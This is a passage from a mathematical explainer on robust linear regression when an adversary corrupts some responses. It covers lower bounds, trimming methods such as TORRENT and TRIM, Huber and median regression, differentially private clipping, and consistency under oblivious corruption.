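cases, for some constant $c > 0$. Halving the target error quadruples the exponent. An algorithm whose sample size is a fixed power of p therefore cannot push its error below a constant multiple of σε. With unlimited computing time, the necessary sample is only about $(p/\varepsilon^2)\,e^{(\varepsilon/\delta)^2}$, up to constants, which for a fixed ratio ε/δ grows in proportion to p.

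The proof constructs corruptions that make the coefficient vector undetectable from simple averages. In uncorrupted data, cases with high responses tend to have inputs that lie further along the direction of the coefficient vector. The adversary chooses false responses that cancel this tendency, along with any trace of the direction in the inputs' variance, third moment and so on, up to a moment of order $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$. In every other direction the inputs are exactly Gaussian. An algorithm that uses only low moments therefore gets the same answers as if all the coefficients were zero. Finding the direction requires higher moments, and the number of combinations of p inputs grows as p raised to the order of the moment.

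A similar result holds for tests that compute a polynomial of the data. Unless the sample has at least $p^{c(\varepsilon/\delta)^2}$ cases, no polynomial whose degree is below a certain power of p separates the hidden slope from no slope well enough for the standard analysis to succeed. Neither result covers every fast algorithm; Gaussian elimination, for example, is not a statistical-query method. The evidence for a barrier is strong, but it does not prove that no polynomial-time method exists.

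The barrier also concerns large p. With one input, an analyst can run the thresholded median regression in seconds, and with two or three, a search over directions is still practical. With hundreds of inputs, an error of σε is the realistic target.

### When the adversary controls all the evidence

All these lower bounds on the error scale with the noise level because the inputs are Gaussian. Gaussian inputs spread the evidence about the slope over many cases, so an adversary who chooses which responses to corrupt must change many of them to hide a large difference between slopes.

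Chen and colleagues show what happens when the evidence is concentrated, using the design in which a single input equals 1 for a share ε of the cases and 0 for the rest. The true slope is either $R$ or $-R$, where $R$ is the range of the true predictions, meaning the largest size they can have. The adversary corrupts all the cases with input 1. If it subtracts $R$ from each of their responses when the slope is $R$, and adds $R$ when the slope is $-R$, it leaves pure noise in both cases. Any estimate of the slope is then wrong by at least $R$ under one of the two truths. The predictions are wrong by the same amount for a share ε of the cases, so the mean squared prediction error is at least

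$$\varepsilon R^2 .$$

The noise level does not appear, and the bound holds even if the honest responses contain no noise at all.

The attack moves each response by $R$, so it stays within a cap of $M = R$. It forces an error of $M\sqrt\varepsilon$ in prediction norm, which equals the largest possible shift of least squares when nothing is assumed about the inputs. On such a design, a more robust method cannot improve on the worst shift of least squares.

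The result changes if the corruptions fall at random, because the adversary then controls only about a share ε of the responses at input 1, and the slope can be estimated from the uncorrupted majority. In this setting, Chen and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose error approaches order $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ as the sample grows, regardless of $R$. The algorithm assumes only that the input vectors have bounded length and that ε stays below 1/2 by a fixed margin.

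In the restaurant example, the fraud ring wrote all 50 ratings of Ethiopian restaurants, so no analysis of the ratings can recover what honest customers thought of those restaurants. If the ring had instead hijacked 50 of the 1,000 accounts at random, two or three of the 50 Ethiopian restaurant ratings would be false, and the median of those ratings would barely change.

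## Discarding large residuals and refitting

An analyst who doesn't know which responses are false can discard the ones that fit worst and refit. Legendre, who published least squares in 1805, recommended this. If some errors look too large, he wrote, "those equations which produced these errors will be rejected", and the others will determine the coefficients. Trimming, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to this passage, repeats Legendre's step until the fit settles. With Gaussian noise and sub-Gaussian inputs, its error is at most of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ however large the corruptions are, which is close to the lower bound of order $\sigma\varepsilon$.

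### The algorithm

The analyst first decides how many cases to discard, ideally the number of corrupted ones, $\varepsilon n$. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Start from some coefficients β.
2. Compute all n residuals $y_i - x_i^\top\beta$ and keep the $(1-\varepsilon)n$ cases whose residuals are smallest in absolute value.
3. Fit least squares to the kept cases, which gives a new β.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the kept set stops changing.

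A discarded case can return in a later round, because step 2 chooses from all the cases again. Neither step can raise the sum of squared residuals over the kept cases, since step 2 finds the best set for the current coefficients and step 3 finds the best coefficients for the current set. There are only finitely many sets, so the algorithm stops. When it does, the coefficients are the least-squares fit to the kept cases, and the kept cases are the ones with the smallest squared residuals under those coefficients.

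In the five-case example, a false last response of 9 raised the slope from 2 to 3. That case has the largest residual, so trimming discards it and the slope returns to 2. If the false response were 9,000, the first fit would have a slope of about 1,801. The last case would still have the largest residual (about 5,398, against 3,598 for the next largest), so the refit would again give 2.

When several responses are false, some may remain after trimming. But any that remain must have fairly small residuals, or the algorithm would have discarded them and kept clean cases instead. This is why trimming works even when the corruptions are unlimited in size, and it is the central step in the proof.

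Versions of the algorithm differ mainly in where they start. TORRENT, by Bhatia and colleagues, starts from a least-squares fit to all the data. Awasthi and colleagues permanently remove the $\varepsilon n$ largest responses, start from β = 0, and stop once a round brings little improvement. Their proof for Gaussian noise doesn't use the initial removal, but the removal matters for other models they cover, such as regressions that predict counts.

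### What resilience provides

The proof requires a bound on how far removing any small group of clean cases can shift a mean. A data set is $(\varepsilon,\tau)$-resilient if the mean of every subset of at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ points lies within $\tau$ of the overall mean. For a large sample of standard Gaussian values, removing the top tenth lowers the mean by 0.195, and removing any other tenth shifts it no further. The sample is therefore resilient with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.195$. A sample that contains one value equal to a billion is not, because removing that value changes the mean by far more than $\tau$.

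Awasthi and colleagues apply the same idea to squares and products. Rescale the inputs so that their covariance is the identity. This changes neither the residuals nor the kept set, so the algorithm doesn't need to know the covariance. Let $u = \beta^* - \hat\beta$ be the coefficient error at a resting point and let $d$ be its length, which is now the prediction norm. If n is at least of order $p/\varepsilon^2$, then with high probability every set $R$ of at most $2\varepsilon n$ cases satisfies

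$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in R}(x_i^\top u)^2 \le C\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\; d^2, \qquad \frac1n\sum_{i\in R}\xi_i^2 \le C\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\;\sigma^2 ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that the proof doesn't specify. The bounds concern the data as they were before the attack. They hold for every small set at once, so it doesn't matter that the adversary picks some of the cases and the algorithm picks others after seeing the responses.

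### The proof for Gaussian noise

Let $K$ be the kept set, $S$ the corrupted set and $D$ the clean cases that the algorithm discarded. Since $\hat\beta$ is the least-squares fit to $K$, its residuals satisfy $\sum_{i\in K} r_i x_i = 0$. Take the inner product with $u$, and move the corrupted cases to the right:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in K\setminus S} r_i\,(x_i^\top u) \;=\; -\frac1n\sum_{i\in K\cap S} r_i\,(x_i^\top u) .$$

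The residual of a clean case is $\xi_i + x_i^\top u$, so the left side equals

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in K\setminus S}(x_i^\top u)^2 \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i\in K\setminus S}\xi_i\,(x_i^\top u) .$$

The kept clean cases are the whole sample minus at most $2\varepsilon n$ cases (the corrupted ones and the discarded clean ones), so by resilience the sum of squares is at least $(1 - C\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon)\,d^2$. In the other sum, noise and inputs are unrelated over the whole sample, so their products average to about $\sigma d\sqrt{p/n}$, which is at most of order $\sigma\varepsilon d$ at this sample size. The missing cases change this sum by at most $C\sigma\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon\; d$, by Cauchy-Schwarz and the two resilience bounds.

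Now apply Cauchy-Schwarz to the corrupted cases on the right. The absolute value of that side is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i\in K\cap S} r_i^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i\in K\cap S}(x_i^\top u)^2} .$$

The second factor contains only inputs, which are clean, so resilience limits it to $d\sqrt{C\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon}$. The first contains false responses, and nothing about the data limits those. The selection rule does. The data contain at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ clean cases and the algorithm keeps exactly that many cases in all, so it discards at least one clean case for every corrupted case it keeps. If the corrupted cases in $K$ had a larger sum of squared residuals than the clean cases in $D$, swapping them would lower the total, and the algorithm would have kept the clean ones. Hence

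$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in K\cap S} r_i^2 \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i\in D}(\xi_i + x_i^\top u)^2 \;\le\; 2C\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\,(\sigma^2+d^2) ,$$

where the last step uses $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2+2b^2$ and resilience again. The product of the two factors is therefore at most a constant times $\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon\,(\sigma+d)\,d$.

Put the two sides together, divide by $d$ and collect the terms that contain it:

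$$d\,\Big(1 - C_1\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big) \;\le\; C_2\,\sigma\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon .$$

If ε is small enough that the bracket is at least 1/2, then $d \le 2C_2\,\sigma\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$. This bound doesn't depend on the corruption cap or the size of the true coefficients. Stopping slightly before a resting point, as Awasthi and colleagues do, adds only a term of order σε.

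The logarithm reflects a weakness of trimming itself. An adversary can corrupt the cases with the most extreme inputs and set each false response so that its residual falls just inside the cutoff. With Gaussian data, both the extreme inputs and the cutoff grow like $\sqrt{2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, so the corrupted cases shift the fit by an amount of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At ε = 0.01 the cutoff is about 2.57σ, and under this attack trimming and refitting has a fixed point about 0.09σ from the true coefficients.

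### What the hidden constants prevent

In the running example, with ε = 0.1, least squares can shift by up to 4.1σ. The rate for trimming is $0.1\cdot\log 10 = 0.23$ times σ, but the theorem allows an unknown constant in front of this rate, and holds only if ε is below another unknown constant. The two figures therefore don't establish an eighteenfold improvement. No method can guarantee an error as small as 0.23σ, because the adversary can always force an error of 0.32σ.

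For large Gaussian samples we can put numbers into the proof. Let $s(\varepsilon)$ be the largest share of the variation in any direction that $\varepsilon n$ cases can carry, which is 0.44 at ε = 0.1. The corrupted cases and the discarded clean cases don't overlap, so together they carry at most $s(2\varepsilon)$, and the product of the square roots of their shares is at most half of that. The argument then gives

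$$d \;\le\; \sigma\,\frac{s(2\varepsilon)+s(\varepsilon)}{1-\tfrac32\,s(2\varepsilon)} .$$

| Corrupted fraction | Rate $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Bound with constants | Worst shift of least squares, cap 20σ | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.046σ | 0.29σ | 0.58σ | 0.03σ |
| 5% | 0.15σ | 2.1σ | 2.3σ | 0.16σ |
| 10% | 0.23σ | 43σ | 4.1σ | 0.32σ |

At 1% corruption, the proof shows that trimming at least halves the worst shift of least squares. At 10%, the trimming bound is 43σ, which is too large to be useful for a cap of 20σ. It is useful for a cap of 1,000σ, where least squares can shift by 206σ. The true worst error of trimming at 10% is probably well below 43σ, since the proof assumes the worst for every term at once, but the theorem doesn't show how far below.

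### TORRENT and the fraction it tolerates

The first guarantee of this kind came from Bhatia and colleagues, who studied when trimming recovers the coefficients exactly from data without noise. They use two conditions on the inputs. Subset strong convexity at level γ means that for every set of γn cases, the smallest eigenvalue of $X_R^\top X_R$ is at least some $\lambda_\gamma > 0$, where $X_R$ contains the inputs in that set. Any such set therefore determines the coefficients uniquely. Subset strong smoothness means that the largest eigenvalue is at most $\Lambda_\gamma$ for every such set, which limits the set's influence on the fit. TORRENT needs convexity for the large sets that it might keep and smoothness for the small sets that the adversary might corrupt.

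Without noise, the error after each refit is exactly the shift caused by the corruptions still in the kept set. Let $B_t$ be the length of the vector of those corruptions in round t, and let $\kappa = \Lambda_\varepsilon/\lambda_{1-\varepsilon}$. The selection rule and Cauchy-Schwarz give

$$B_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; \kappa^2B_t^2 + 2\kappa B_tB_{t+1} .$$

Solving this quadratic inequality gives $B_{t+1} \le (1+\sqrt2)\,\kappa B_t$. If $(1+\sqrt2)\kappa < 1$, the surviving corruption shrinks by a constant factor in every round, and the fit converges to the true coefficients. For Gaussian inputs, Bhatia and colleagues prove that the factor is below 0.9 when the analyst discards less than 1/65 of the data (about 1.5%) and at least as many cases as the adversary corrupted. Larger corruptions only add rounds, at most 66 for a thousandfold increase.

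The method can handle far more corruption than 1/65, even in the worst case. With a large Gaussian sample and rescaled inputs, $\Lambda_\varepsilon/n$ is $s(\varepsilon)$ and $\lambda_{1-\varepsilon}/n$ is $1-s(\varepsilon)$, so TORRENT's own condition holds up to ε ≈ 5.4%. Setting σ = 0 in the bound with constants shows that every resting point is exact as long as $s(2\varepsilon)$ is below 2/3, which allows corruption of up to about 10.5%.

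Trimming can fail soon after that. Suppose a single Gaussian input has a true slope of 1, there is no noise, and the algorithm starts from a slope of 0. An adversary takes the eighth of the cases with the most extreme inputs (those beyond ±1.53) and changes their responses to −1.13 where the input is positive and 1.13 where it is negative. At a slope of 0, these cases have residuals of size 1.13, while the clean cases with inputs between 1.15 and 1.53 in size have larger residuals, so trimming discards the clean cases. The refit gives a slope of −0.002, which leaves the kept set unchanged, so the algorithm stops there.

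The same attack fails if the algorithm starts from least squares. The first slope is then 0.22, every false response has a residual of at least 1.46, and no clean residual exceeds 1.20. Trimming discards all the false responses and recovers the slope exactly.

In experiments, Bhatia and colleagues achieved exact or nearly exact recovery at a much higher level of corruption, around 40%. But they chose the corrupted cases at random and drew each corruption from a range symmetric about zero, up to five times the largest clean response. Such corruptions mostly cancel, so the first least-squares fit is already close to the truth and the false responses stand out. Larger corruptions reduced the error because they were easier to spot. In experiments with more inputs than cases but only a few nonzero coefficients, a variant of TORRENT succeeded with 70% of the responses corrupted. No method could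 do this against an adversary who can choose which responses to corrupt and can corrupt half or more of them.

Theory supports this optimism for oblivious corruption. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) proves that a version of trimming with a randomised, adaptive cutoff converges to the true coefficients even if the corrupted fraction approaches 1 as the sample grows.

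### From σ to σε log(1/ε)

With noise, the original TORRENT guarantee is much weaker. It only bounds the error by a constant times $\sigma$, even if the adversary corrupts only one response and the sample is very large. In the running example, least squares with only a few corruptions would have a smaller error than this bound. The bound is weak because the proof compares the lengths of whole residual vectors. It therefore treats the full length of the noise vector, about $\sigma\sqrt n$, as potentially harmful, although noise that is unrelated to the inputs mostly averages out.

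*Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) adapts a lemma from a 2017 sequel to TORRENT to study a close variant of trimming, which estimates the corruptions and subtracts them instead of discarding cases. The resulting bound includes only the noise on the worst small set of cases, plus ordinary sampling error. For sub-Gaussian noise and inputs, this gives an error of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound still multiplies the noise on a small set by a factor computed from all the inputs, although only the inputs in a small set matter. Awasthi and colleagues restrict both factors in Cauchy-Schwarz to small sets, which gives the missing factor of $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

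Pensia and colleagues left open whether the weaker rate came from trimming itself or from their analysis. Awasthi and colleagues showed that, for Gaussian noise, it came from the analysis. Ignoring constants and the extra logarithm, the two rates are close at 10% corruption (0.32σ and 0.23σ) but far apart at 0.01% (0.01σ and 0.0009σ).

Trimming has weaker guarantees when the noise is heavy-tailed. If the noise has k bounded moments, Pensia and colleagues prove an error of order $\sigma\varepsilon^{1/2-1/k}$ once the sample is large. For k = 4 this is $\sigma\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and for k = 2 it doesn't shrink with ε. Clean cases with heavy-tailed noise can have very large residuals, which can make a false response hard to detect by its residual.

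### The TRIM guarantee

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version of trimming called TRIM as a defence against deliberate poisoning. The attacker adds αn poisoned cases to n clean ones instead of altering existing cases, so the corrupted fraction is $\varepsilon = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. TRIM fits the regression to a random subset of n cases, keeps the n cases with the smallest residuals, and repeats with those cases until the loss stops changing.

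Their main theorem concerns the best possible choice of n cases and coefficients together. For least squares, it states that some subset of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean cases has a mean squared error, under the coefficients of this global optimum, of at most

$$1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

times the mean squared error of the clean fit on the clean data. At α = 0.2 the factor is 1.25. A short argument proves it. The n clean cases with their own least-squares fit are one candidate, so the optimum has at most their sum of squared residuals. The n cases that the optimum keeps include at least $(1-\alpha)n$ clean ones. The sum of squares over those is no larger than the total, and dividing by $(1-\alpha)n$ instead of n gives the factor. The argument makes no assumption about the inputs, the noise or the poisoned cases.

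In exchange for that generality, the theorem covers only some of the clean cases, and those may contain no information about the coefficient that the attacker wants to change. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 honest ratings are for Ethiopian restaurants and all give 4 stars, and that the other 950 lie within two stars of their average. A fraud ring adds 60 one-star ratings of Ethiopian restaurants, so α = 0.06. The global optimum keeps the 60 false ratings, which it fits perfectly, and 940 honest ratings of other restaurants. The theorem holds on those 940 ratings, but the fit predicts 1 star for Ethiopian restaurants, which is wrong by 3 stars.

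Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on such a subset should be close to the error on all the clean data if α is small. This is true when the clean data are resilient, but the indicator for Ethiopian restaurants violates that condition. Even with resilience, a bound on the mean squared error only weakly constrains the coefficients. The clean mean squared error is about $\sigma^2 + d^2$, so a factor of 1.25 allows an error of $d = 0.5\sigma$. In general, this argument gives an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the proof by Awasthi and colleagues gives $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

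The theorem also says nothing about the fit that TRIM actually returns. Jagielski and colleagues prove that TRIM terminates, but it may stop at a local optimum, and they know of no efficient way to find the global one. Suppose that 18 clean cases have $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, and the attacker adds two cases with $x = 10$ and $y = 10$. Least squares through the origin gives a slope of 0.92, with residuals of 0.92 in size for the clean cases and 0.83 for the false ones. Trimming two cases removes two clean ones, the slope rises to 0.93, and the algorithm stops. The global optimum is a slope of 0 with no error at all, so no multiple of its error bounds the error of the returned fit. (In their experiments, TRIM's mean squared error was usually within 1% of the clean value.)

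### Choosing a starting point

The proof by Awasthi and colleagues applies to every point where the algorithm can stop, so when its conditions hold, the starting point affects only the number of rounds. The 20-case example violates those conditions because two cases account for 92% of the variation in the input. Starting from a slope of 0 would work in this example only because the true slope is 0. If the clean responses were 1 and the two false ones 0, the true slope would be 1, and an algorithm started from 0 would keep both false cases and stop at a slope of 0.07.

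Random starts are harder to exploit. In the original version of the example, a random subset of 18 cases leaves out at least one false case 19% of the time. The first slope is then low enough that both false cases have the largest residuals, and trimming recovers the true slope. With ten random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and the analyst can recognise the successful fit by its smaller trimmed sum of squares. However, random starts succeed less often as the data grow. With 1,800 clean cases and 200 false ones in the same two positions, a random start must leave out at least 37 false cases to succeed. It leaves out 20 on average, and fewer than one start in 10,000 leaves out enough. Removing or limiting high-leverage cases before trimming is more reliable.

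### Choosing how many cases to discard

The selection argument fails if the analyst discards fewer cases than the adversary corrupted. If the adversary corrupts 100 responses and the analyst discards 99, at least one false response stays in the fit, and there may be no discarded clean case to limit its residual. The error is then unlimited unless the size of the corruptions is capped.

Discarding too many cases is safer than discarding too few. As Pensia and colleagues note, data with a corrupted fraction of 2% also satisfy the definition for 5%, so an upper limit on ε is enough for the guarantee. The rate in the guarantee then depends on that limit, not the true fraction, and here rises from 0.08σ to 0.15σ. Even an analyst who knows the probability of corruption needs some margin. If each of 1,000 responses is false with probability 0.1, the number of false responses has a mean of 100 and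 a standard deviation of 9.5, so discarding 130 cases is safer than discarding 100.

Overtrimming also wastes information. In a large clean sample with Gaussian noise, discarding the 10% of cases with the largest residuals increases the variance of the coefficients as much as losing 44% of the cases at random. The remaining residuals have a standard deviation of 0.79σ instead of σ, so standard errors computed from them without a correction are too small.

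Knowing the exact corrupted fraction doesn't help if the false responses have ordinary-sized residuals. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) compares several methods for training a predictor whose output feeds into an optimisation problem, and gives trimming the true corrupted fraction. Trimming beat every other method when the corruptions were Gaussian errors with no preferred direction, but when they all pushed in a direction chosen to change the final decision, it lost to a method that reweights cases by their effect on decisions for a set of clean validation cases. That method has an advantage over trimming because it requires some cases that the analyst already knows are clean.

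## Loss functions and weights that limit each response's influence

Trimming keeps each case in full or drops it, and at 10% corruption it is proven only to keep the error within 43σ. Most methods in this section keep every case but limit how much its response can influence the fit. The simplest of them, median regression, has an error of at most about 0.6σ at 10% corruption when the inputs are Gaussian and the sample is large. That bound is within a factor of two of the unavoidable error.

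### Capping the pull of a response

Suppose a fit minimises a sum of losses $\sum_i h(r_i)$ over the residuals $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top\beta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_i \psi(r_i)\,x_i = 0 , \qquad \psi = h' .$$

The number $\psi(r_i)$ is the pull of response $i$. For the squared loss $r^2/2$, the pull is the residual itself, so a large enough false response can outweigh all the others. For the absolute loss $|r|$, which median regression uses, the pull is 1 or −1 however large the residual is. The Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, combines the two:

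$$h_R(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le R \\ R\,(|r|-\tfrac12R) & |r|>R. \end{cases}$$

Its pull equals the residual up to a threshold $R$ and stays at $\pm R$ beyond it.

In the five-case example (inputs −2 to 2, true slope 2), a false last response of 9 gives a least-squares slope of 3. With $R=1$, only the last residual exceeds the threshold, so the Huber slope solves $6(2-\beta) + 2\cdot 1 = 0$, which gives 2.33. Median regression gives exactly 2. The Huber and median slopes would be the same if the false response were 9,000.

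A small $R$ gives better protection but makes the estimates less precise when the data are clean. With Gaussian noise, the variance of median regression is 1.57 times that of least squares, whereas the variance of a Huber fit with $R = 1.345\sigma$ is only 5% higher. Setting such a threshold requires an estimate of $\sigma$. Median regression needs no tuning, which Pensia and colleagues count in its favour, but its accuracy depends on how much of the noise lies close to zero. If the noise in every response is either $-\sigma$ or $\sigma$ with equal probability, median regression fits about equally well with any intercept within $\sigma$ of the true one.

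Both losses cap $\psi(r_i)$ but not the input that multiplies it, so a false response at an extreme input still has a large effect.

### Huber regression as a search for the corruptions

Huber regression is equivalent to estimating the corruptions along with the coefficients. Give each response its own correction $b_i$, and charge for corrections so that most of them are zero:

$$\min_{\beta,\,b}\ \tfrac12\|y-X\beta-b\|_2^2 + R\sum_i|b_i| .$$

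The second term is an L1 penalty. For fixed β the problem separates into one small problem per case, which is to minimise $\tfrac12(r_i-b_i)^2+R|b_i|$. If $|r_i|\le R$, the best correction is zero and the cost is $\tfrac12r_i^2$. Otherwise the best correction moves the residual back to $\pm R$, so $b_i = r_i - R\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)$, and the cost is

$$\tfrac12R^2 + R(|r_i|-R) = R\,(|r_i|-\tfrac12R) .$$

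This is the Huber loss in both cases, so the two problems have the same coefficients.

In the five-case example, the estimated correction is 3.33, although the true corruption is 5. Subtracting the estimated correction reduces the last response to 5.67, and least squares on the corrected data gives the Huber slope of 2.33. The L1 penalty leaves a residual of size $R$ in each corrected case, which is the influence that the false response still has on the fit.

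### Guarantees with clean inputs

The earlier Cauchy-Schwarz bound on the shift of least squares carries over to Huber regression, with $2R$ in place of the corruption cap $M$. Rescale the inputs so that their covariance is the identity, and let $u=\beta^*-\hat\beta$ have length $d$. Let $r_i^0=\xi_i+x_i^\top u$ be the residual that case $i$ would have if its response were honest. The pulls of the actual residuals balance, so

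$$\frac1n\sum_i\psi(r_i^0)\,x_i^\top u = \frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\big[\psi(r_i^0)-\psi(r_i)\big]\,x_i^\top u \le 2R\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}|x_i^\top u| .$$

For sub-Gaussian inputs, Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the right side by $2RK\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(2/\varepsilon)}\;d$. When the sample is large and the error $d$ is small, the left side is about $cd^2$, where $c$ is the fraction of uncorrupted noise values within $\pm R$. With $R=\sigma$ and Gaussian noise, $c$ is 0.68. Dividing both sides by $cd$ gives an error of order $\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, however large the corrupted responses are.

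Pensia and colleagues prove this rate for Huber regression with Gaussian inputs, with an added sampling term of order $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$. Their adversary can choose which cases to corrupt and can change inputs as well as responses, so their method first filters the inputs. Dalalyan and Thompson earlier analysed Huber regression with clean Gaussian inputs and an adversary that chooses which responses to corrupt. Liu and colleagues summarise that guarantee as an error of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(n/\delta)$, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The guarantee requires a sample size that grows with the square of the condition number $\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ of the inputs' covariance.

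For median regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues give the rate $\sigma(\sqrt{p/n}+\varepsilon)$, without the logarithm, because their adversary corrupts responses at random locations. With Gaussian inputs and noise and a large sample, we can calculate how much the choice of locations matters. Let $q$ again be the threshold that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds in size with probability ε. The argument above then becomes

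$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+d^2}} \le 2e^{-q^2/2}$$

for a location-choosing adversary. Against a random-location adversary, the right side is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$.

| Corrupted fraction | Median regression, random locations | Median regression, chosen locations | Trimming bound, chosen locations | Unavoidable error, chosen locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010σ | 0.073σ | 0.29σ | 0.03σ |
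| 5% | 0.053σ | 0.31σ | 2.1σ | 0.16σ |
| 10% | 0.11σ | 0.60σ | 43σ | 0.32σ |

The figures for chosen locations are nearly exact. When 10% of responses are corrupted, an adversary who corrupts those at extreme inputs can cause an error of about 0.59σ. The bound becomes infinite when $2e^{-q^2/2}$ reaches 1, at a corrupted fraction of 23.9%. Beyond that fraction, the adversary can move the fit arbitrarily far.

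### Clipping gradients for private regression

Liu and colleagues limit each response's influence so that their regression both tolerates false responses and satisfies differential privacy, which means that changing one person's data barely changes the distribution of the output. Private methods usually fit by gradient descent. At each step they limit the size of each case's contribution, average the contributions, and add enough random noise to hide any one of them.

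The contribution of case $i$ is its residual times its input. Earlier methods clip the length of this product, which leaves a gap that an adversary can use. Suppose the limit is 10 and a case has a single input of 0.1. A false response with a residual of 100 contributes exactly 10, so it passes unclipped. Liu and colleagues clip the two factors separately:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - \eta\Big(\frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_\Theta(x_i)\,\mathrm{clip}_{\theta_t}(x_i^\top\beta_t-y_i) + \text{privacy noise}\Big) ,$$

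where η is the step size. With $\Theta=2$ and $\theta_t=5$, no contribution can exceed 10, so the added noise is the same as before, but the false response now contributes only 0.5.

The inputs are clean, so Θ is needed only for privacy, and the algorithm sets it high enough that it clips no input. If θ were constant, the rest of the step would be gradient descent on the Huber loss with $R=\theta$. But a poor early fit gives honest cases large residuals, and a low threshold would clip many of them. The algorithm therefore estimates the typical size of an honest residual at every step and sets $\theta_t$ in proportion. It splits the data into batches, computes a trimmed mean of the squared residuals in each, and sorts these means into bins whose upper edges are each twice the lower. The fullest bin, chosen with added noise for privacy, gives the mean squared residual to within a factor of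 four. This is accurate enough that at most about εn honest cases exceed the threshold.

For sub-Gaussian inputs and noise, the final error is of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ against a location-choosing adversary, up to further logarithms of the sample size and the number of inputs. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound explains the rate. The last thresholds are of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, and putting that in place of $M$ in the sub-Gaussian bound adds a second factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. Up to logarithms, the method needs

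$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}\;p}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}\,\varepsilon}$$

cases, where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ is the privacy parameter and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The first term is the cost of accuracy and the second the cost of privacy. No earlier efficient algorithm for linear regression guaranteed both privacy and robustness. However, the guarantee fails if the adversary can also change inputs, because false cases whose inputs all point the same way can bias the average of the clipped contributions.

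### Why oblivious corruptions average out

If the inputs have mean zero, an oblivious adversary's false responses shift the slope in opposite directions at positive and negative inputs, and their effects cancel on average.

Norman and colleagues prove this for the Huber loss in a few lines. For a corrupted case, average the loss over the input first. Since $h_R$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

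$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_R(x^\top(\beta-\beta^*)-\xi-b)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[h_R(\mathbb{E}[x]^\top(\beta-\beta^*)-\xi-b)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h_R(-\xi-b)\big] ,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[x]=0$ and $x$ is independent of ξ and $b$. The right side is the expected loss at $\beta=\beta^*$. So even the corrupted cases, on average, favour the true coefficients or are neutral about them, and corruption doesn't move the minimum of the expected loss.

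The same argument works for squared loss if the corruptions have finite variance. The advantage of the capped pull is in finite samples. Corruptions of size $M$ add a random error of about $M\sqrt{\varepsilon p/n}$ to least squares, which can be large even when $n$ is large. With a pull of at most $R$, the random error in the average pull is at most about $R\sqrt{p/n}$ for corruptions of any size. Only the honest share, $1-\varepsilon$, reliably brings the fit back towards the truth, so dividing by that share gives the error. With $R$ of order σ, this is

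$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac pn} ,$$

which is also the minimax rate, as Diakonikolas and colleagues report. For any fixed ε below 1, the error goes to zero as $n$ grows, and it can do so even if ε approaches 1 slowly enough.

Suppose that 90% of 100,000 responses are false and the model has ten coefficients. The rate gives an error of 0.1σ, compared with 0.01σ for clean data. An analyst who knew which 10,000 responses were honest could get an error of 0.032σ by using only those. The increase from 0.032σ to 0.1σ comes from not knowing which responses are honest.

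The requirement that inputs have mean zero excludes intercepts. Norman and colleagues give an example in which the only input always equals 1 and the true coefficient is either 1 or −1. The adversary flips the sign of a random half of the responses. Half the responses are then 1 and half are −1 whichever coefficient is true, so the coefficient can't be determined from any amount of data. If the inputs vary in every direction, subtracting their means solves the problem for the slopes. This leaves a constant, which behaves like part of the corruption because it doesn't depend on the input.

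### Consistent Robust Regression and its successors

For years, guarantees for efficient methods didn't reflect this advantage. When a constant fraction of responses was corrupted, the L1 formulation above had an error guarantee of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\log n}$, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. That guarantee bounds the combined error in the coefficients and the estimated corruptions. Each corruption appears in only one noisy response, so no method can estimate it to within much less than σ, and the combined bound can't go to zero.

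Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues, in *Consistent Robust Regression* (2017), gave the first efficient method with a proof that the coefficients approach their true values while an oblivious adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the responses. Their algorithm, CRR, starts with an estimated corruption vector of zero and repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the estimated corruptions from the responses and fit least squares.
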